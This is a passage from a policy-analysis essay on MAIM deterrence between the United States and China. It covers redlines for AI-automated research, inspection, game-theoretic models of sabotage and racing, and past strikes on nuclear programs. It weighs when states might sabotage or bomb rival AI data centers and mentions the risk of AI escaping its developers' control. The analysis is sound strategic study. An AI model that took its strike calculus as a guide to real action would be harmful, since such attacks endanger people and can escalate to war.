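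A foreign government would have had trouble seeing even this much. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump in progress, with the old rate continuing otherwise. The acceleration becomes clear only with data on models the company had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a public document in August, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version of that document, the company said it might already have exceeded that factor.

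Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. So a company with a written threshold and complete access to its own data had been unsure for months whether it had crossed that threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that specialists are also finding the relevant capabilities harder to measure.

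The recursion redline has a further weakness if, as Delaney argues, the danger comes from the gap between the two countries. Suppose one country starts six months ahead and doubles its pace, while its rival's pace stays the same. A year later the leader is a year and a half ahead, measured at the rival's pace, even though people have directed the research throughout. A rival that cannot copy the leader's methods might feel compelled to strike well before recursion begins.

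### Vague redlines and warning shots

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. Besides the American warnings about cyberattacks, they cite the law, which constrains people with terms it never fully defines, such as "reasonable". They concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would be useless, and expect continuing talks to make the limits clearer.

Vagueness can deter, but the examples of cyberattacks and legal standards make it look easier than it would be for AI. If a cyberattack blacked out the American power grid, everyone would know the grid was down, and the uncertainty would be about how Washington would respond. If recursion were forbidden, the two governments could disagree about whether it had happened. A court hears both sides before it decides what was reasonable, but under MAIM the government that felt threatened would decide for itself, probably from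 secret evidence.

A vague line might at least encourage a cautious developer to stay well clear of it, but that is harder when there is much to gain near the line. Anthropic's experience suggests that AI-assisted research becomes more valuable as people do less of the work, so companies have a strong reason to go as close to the line as they dare.

Hendrycks and Khoja would use early, limited attacks as warnings, which deals better with uncertainty. A government that corrupts a training run by mistake does much less harm than one that fires missiles by mistake, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence. But the warning may use up the means of carrying out the threat, because engineers who discover one intrusion will look for others, and the next attack will probably do less to reduce the danger.

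### When waiting becomes too expensive

That loss of access can make a government strike on ambiguous evidence when it would otherwise have waited. Suppose again that the project is equally likely to be harmless (q = 0) or very dangerous (q = 0.6), but that the government needs a year instead of a month to learn which. A strike today is still worth −23, with −20 from the strike itself and −3 from the tenth of the danger that it leaves.

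If a strike next year would work just as well, waiting is worth −13, as before, and the state should wait.

Now suppose that the rival is hardening its project against sabotage by burying, dispersing or better securing it, and that this will cut e to 0.3 within the year. Striking a dangerous project would then be worth −20 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 100, or −62, compared with −60 for leaving it alone, so the state would not strike. Waiting is therefore worth half of −60, or −30, and the state does better to strike today.

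| e after a year | Value of waiting | Better choice today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −13 | Wait |
| 0.7 | −19 | Wait |
| 0.5 | −25 | Strike |
| 0.3 | −30 | Strike |

The state's choice changes when it expects e to fall below about 0.57. Its evidence about the project is the same in every row, and the project is harmless in half the cases where it strikes.

A fast-moving project can also make waiting worse than striking now, even without hardening. The figures so far assume that the rival cannot win dominance during the year. If half of a dangerous project's chance of winning falls within that year and e is still 0.9, waiting is worth −23.5, slightly worse than striking now.

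### Whether to leave AI projects vulnerable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would avoid this problem by leaving AI projects open to sabotage. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their missile defenses. By staying vulnerable to retaliation, each side reassured the other. Similarly, a government that can still sabotage its rival's project next year has less reason to do it today.

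The analogy with missile defense works best for a project that really is a bid for dominance, because protecting it threatens the rival much as missile defenses would. It works less well for ordinary AI services, because protecting them takes away little that the rival needs for its own safety. AI companies also have other reasons for good security. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, calls for keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, and many of the measures that keep out thieves would also keep out a foreign government's saboteurs. The ABM Treaty restricted large radars and interceptor sites, which had a much more distinct purpose.

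Mazarr takes the opposite view. His Resilient Equilibrium strategy would conceal and disperse parts of the American AI industry, harden others, defend them actively and build in redundancy, so that no one could expect to disable the whole industry with a surprise attack. It also calls for better intelligence, promises of restraint, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy combines resilience with new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. It aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave future leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

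Once hardening is complete, it removes the temptation to strike. If e is 0.3 today, an immediate strike is worth −20 − 0.7 × 0.3 × 100, or −41, while leaving the project alone is worth −30. The danger comes earlier, while attacks still work but the rival can see that they soon won't. Hendrycks and Khoja say that defending against every form of sabotage would take significant time and effort. They mean this as evidence that projects will stay vulnerable, but if a country decided to harden anyway, its rival would have a long time to consider striking.

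Part of the resilience agenda avoids this difficulty. Mazarr also wants to protect critical infrastructure, prepare society to function through disruption, and preserve the ability to retaliate. These measures, like Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures, reduce what a country would lose if its rival pulled ahead. In the example, if the worried state can lower L from 100 to 50, a strike today is worth −21.5 and waiting −15, even if hardening will cut e to 0.3. Waiting is better whenever L is below about 74. A government following either strategy would be better off strengthening its society and its deterrent first and hardening its most advanced AI projects later, although rivals could misread some of the new military capabilities as preparations to attack.

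### What inspection would change

Inspection would help most by letting the worried state learn now, rather than later, whether the project was dangerous. If inspectors could reliably tell it today, it would strike only if the project was dangerous, and its expected loss would fall from 23 to 13 even with hardening about to begin. The developer would also have a reason to keep its project harmless. Without inspection, the state in the closing-window example attacks whether or not the project is dangerous, so the developer gains nothing from restraint. If the project turned out to be dangerous, inspection would confirm the case for attacking it.

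In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers how a US-China agreement might work. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Data centers would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed body would compare them with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. Such a system could reveal a large undeclared training run. To detect a recursion, it would also have to monitor the computing power that companies use to run their models, and establish whether people or AI systems were directing the research.

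That would require intrusive access, and Daley warns that each increase in assurance may expose valuable secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection.

METR faced the same conflict at Anthropic, even though the company had invited it in. It spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. American and Chinese inspectors could hardly expect better access to laboratories in each other's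 countries.

Daley thinks both sides might accept monitoring if neither expected a small lead to last. A state that expected to keep its lead would have little reason to join, even though its rival would be most afraid in that case. MAIM's proponents would use the threat of sabotage to persuade the leading state to accept monitoring. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a working threat to obtain the inspections.

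Abecassis would avoid this circular problem by drawing the redline much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier redlines once inspections are in place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. An earlier redline would leave more time to investigate a suspicious project and make a false alarm less likely. But complying would require a country to give up much more than automated research, which would leave it with less to lose from an attack.

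## What models, exercises and past strikes show

No government has openly attacked a rival's AI project to keep it from superintelligence, so nobody can measure how often fear of falling behind leads to a maiming attack. The available evidence is expert judgment, game theory and a few attacks on nuclear programs.

### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash ask how continued progress toward AGI would affect international stability, setting aside whether AGI is technically close. They identify the conditions that favor preventive war and apply them to three scenarios. *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025), quotes their four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, where conflict includes excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger.

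These variables fit the earlier condition that a strike is worthwhile if e × q × L > C. The expected shift in power determines q, the chance that the rival wins dominance, and L, the loss if it does. For AI, both are lower if the technology spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a country that is behind then has time to catch up. A national leader who already expects a stronger rival to attack or coerce their country will also estimate a higher L. The effectiveness of an attack, e, depends on whether AGI needs a few very large data centers. The cost, C, depends mainly on whether the attack would lead to a general war.

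Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, though they give no figure. A later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. War is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Leaders would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting an equally ruinous war.

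An attacker would need to hold all these beliefs at once, which is a good reason to expect few attacks. But the beliefs could form together, because clear evidence of an intelligence explosion would make the shift in power look larger, faster and more permanent within the same month. Clark concludes from this that teaching policymakers how powerful AI may become could itself make an attack more likely.

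Burdette and Demelash also find that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. MAIM mostly concerns the second kind of attack, in which a laggard stops the leader before it succeeds. One plausible reason for the difference is that AGI could protect an attacker from reprisals. In the earlier example, a missile strike worth 27 did not justify expected reprisals of 60. If the attacker's AI could block most of those reprisals and reduce the expected harm to 20, the same strike would be worthwhile. If this explanation is right, deterrence that works before AGI could fail soon after one side gets it.

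### What the games assume

Two RAND papers that use formal models reach gloomier conclusions about how the race would go. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

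The conclusion that both countries will sabotage each other depends on the assumption that a country gains more by sabotaging a cooperative rival than by cooperating with it. Suppose, for illustration, that each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Sabotage is then better by 1 whatever the rival does. If reprisals reduce the lone saboteur's payoff from 4 to 2, each country still does better to sabotage a rival that is sabotaging it, but it does better to cooperate with a rival that cooperates. Mutual cooperation is then a second equilibrium, alongside mutual sabotage.

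Root then adds three complications, each of which increases the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable: the prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. In the illustrative game, wonder weapons might raise the lone saboteur's payoff from 4 to 8 and lower the victim's from 0 to −5, so that sabotage is better by 5 or 6 instead of 1. Root finds some room for cooperation only after adding the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that its developers cannot control.

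MAIM's proponents want the threat of sabotage to persuade countries not to race, but in Root's equilibrium the countries do sabotage each other. The model therefore supports the claim that great powers have reasons to disrupt each other's projects, but gives little support to the claim that this would lead to a stable peace.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave attack out altogether. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost, c. Accelerating is then the better choice whatever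 the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating while its rival does not. If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and each can expect 50, compared with 60 if both had gone slowly. If c is 20, a country no longer gains by accelerating against a slow rival. It still gains by accelerating against a fast one, because c then falls on both countries whatever it does. Both going slowly and both accelerating are then equilibria, and the countries will choose the first only if they trust each other enough.

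Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the real race is the second kind, a trust dilemma. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also believe that racing toward it risks great-power war and loss of control over the AI. The disagreement is about how large c is compared with the prize, which algebra can't settle.

Abraham and colleagues' model includes war between great powers only as part of c, alongside misuse and uncontrolled AI, and countries incur c only when AGI arrives. The model therefore leaves out a war that starts earlier, which is the kind MAIM's critics fear. It also leaves out MAIM's intended result, because it assumes that one country is certain to get AGI. The model can help explain why countries race, but it cannot predict whether one of them would strike.

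An extension of the model, which is not in the paper, adds sabotage. It keeps c at 10 and assumes that a successful attack lowers the victim's payoff by 40 without changing who gets AGI. If rivals hit an accelerating project 60 percent of the time and a slow one 10 percent of the time, accelerating adds 20 to a country's expected losses. That exceeds the gain of 16, so going slowly is better whatever the rival does. But if rivals have trouble telling the projects apart and hit slow ones 50 percent of the time, accelerating adds only 4, and both countries race as before. Besides harming their victims, attacks on slow projects therefore weaken the incentive to go slowly.

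Abraham and colleagues also let the race last many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Suppose first that each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. With c at 10, accelerating against a slow rival still gains 6 on arrival. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent a round, going slowly is stable provided it earns at least 0.67 more in each round before AGI than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 6 more. Cooperation is therefore harder when AGI seems near. Even a difference of 0.67 may be hard to achieve, since a country that develops AI faster would normally expect to earn more before AGI arrives.

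If countries can instead react to what their rivals have done, each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. This threat can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, both countries do better in the meantime under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration, and each can detect cheating. But Root finds that repetition makes matters worse, so the result depends heavily on the details of the model. A threat of future punishment restrains a country only if the country expects the punishment to matter, which it may not if it is about to win decisively.

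### Putting numbers on MAIM

If the United States tried to build superintelligence alone, Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If China did expect this, Delaney puts the chance that it would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at about 60 percent. Delaney also gives about a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as proposed.

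The first two probabilities together give a 42 percent chance of attacks that delay American AI by six months or more. The United States refuses to back down in 40 percent of those cases, so the chance of serious attacks without an American retreat is about 17 percent. Attacks that cause shorter delays would add to these figures. However, Delaney's range of possible attacks starts with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, and these are much more likely than missile strikes.

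These are one researcher's judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Lowering all three by ten percentage points reduces the estimate for MAIM from 25 to 15 percent, and raising them by ten increases it to 39 percent. The chance of serious attacks without an American retreat changes much less, from 15 to 17 percent, because the chance that the United States gives in rises with the chance of attack. The 25 percent covers cases in which China attacks first and the United States backs down afterward, so it includes little deterrence in the ordinary sense, although Delaney notes that the United States might choose not to race if it expected this.

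The first premise depends partly on whether China could keep up. American frontier models are only months ahead of China's, according to the research group Epoch AI. But Delaney points out that China has less computing power, so it might be unable to compete even if it had the same models. That makes it harder for Chinese leaders to count on catching up quickly, which strengthens the case for the first two premises.

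But the first premise is about what Chinese leaders expect, and they may not see the danger. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers in general to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Delaney's estimate of 70 percent looks somewhat high for the Chinese government of 2026, though it assumes that the government's awareness will grow.

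### The American talk of bombing data centers

In Delaney's example, China attacks the United States. In September 2026 the press reported a proposal for the reverse, under headlines such as *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). The official, Jacob Stokes, served on the national security staff under President Obama and wrote the CNAS report of August 27. At an online event the following week, he said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project.

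Stokes, a think-tank scholar, was giving advice about contingency planning, and the US government had not adopted it. One of the main recommendations in his report is an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes the report as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Still, the proposal shows that preventive attack has entered ordinary policy debate in Washington. Stokes had in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough, the kind of progress that American intelligence would find hardest to confirm.

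*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises on how the United States should prepare for AGI, built around a scenario called Two Moonshots. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor led participants through an AI crisis and asked them what it meant for American security. Such exercises are good for finding out what officials would need to know before acting. They are poor evidence of how often a government would attack, because participants would not suffer the reprisals, and the exercises cannot show how Chinese leaders would respond.

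### Strikes on nuclear programs

The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when the Kennedy and Johnson administrations studied ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including air attacks. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A 1964 State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks of attacking. That September, Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb the next month. American analysts had expected a plutonium device, but the bomb used uranium, so an attack on plutonium production might have left the source of the bomb's uranium intact.

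Israel chose differently in 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. The raid succeeded militarily, but its effect on Iraq's nuclear ambitions is less clear. Saddam Hussein's government responded with a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether Iraq would have built a bomb sooner without the raid. In the earlier condition, e was close to 1 for the reactor but much lower for the program as a whole.

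The campaign against Iran's nuclear program escalated from covert sabotage to open bombing, roughly as in MAIM's escalation ladder. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, which Iran then replaced. In June 2025 Israel began openly bombing Iran in a campaign it called preemptive, although it was preventive by the strict definition. The United States joined nine days later with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The strikes delayed Iran's program by a few months according to an early American intelligence assessment, and by one to two years according to a later Pentagon estimate. Inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium, so the attackers knew less about that part of the program than they had before the strikes.

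In March 2026, during a further conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks showed that a much weaker country can retaliate by hitting computing facilities, including those in countries allied with its opponent, although Iran was not trying to stop anyone from reaching superintelligence.

These cases support MAIM's claim that states will sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, and Abecassis's warning that sabotage tends to delay a project rather than end it. A delay of a few months might matter more in an AI race decided by a lead of that length than it does against a nuclear program, which is dangerous whenever it succeeds. But AI projects may be harder to assess from outside. Bomb programs have distinctive materials and buildings, and American and other foreign observers still misjudged them.

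### When the target has nuclear weapons

Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but China and the United States can. A closer precedent is the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969, when China already had a small nuclear arsenal. After deadly border clashes, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never attacked the sites. China's nuclear weapons were probably only one reason, since a war with such a large country would have been daunting anyway.

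The risk of nuclear retaliation makes a strike less attractive, but a strike can still be worthwhile if that risk is low enough. Suppose again that a strike has a benefit of 27, that its harms other than nuclear war come to 10, and that a nuclear war would be twice as bad as the rival's dominance, or 200. The strike is then worthwhile only if its chance of causing a nuclear war is below 8.5 percent. A covert cyberattack might easily meet that condition, but a missile attack on data centers in the rival's homeland probably would not.

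AI might change this calculation by making retaliation less certain. A country that believed its AI could disarm its rival would be less restrained by fear of retaliation. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House and RAND, discusses whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

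Leaders have also accepted much greater risks than 8.5 percent. Kennedy later put the chance of the Soviet Union going to war over the missiles in Cuba at between one in three and even. Several of his advisers had wanted to bomb the missile sites at once. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, which gave Khrushchev time to withdraw the missiles. In exchange for the withdrawal, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba.
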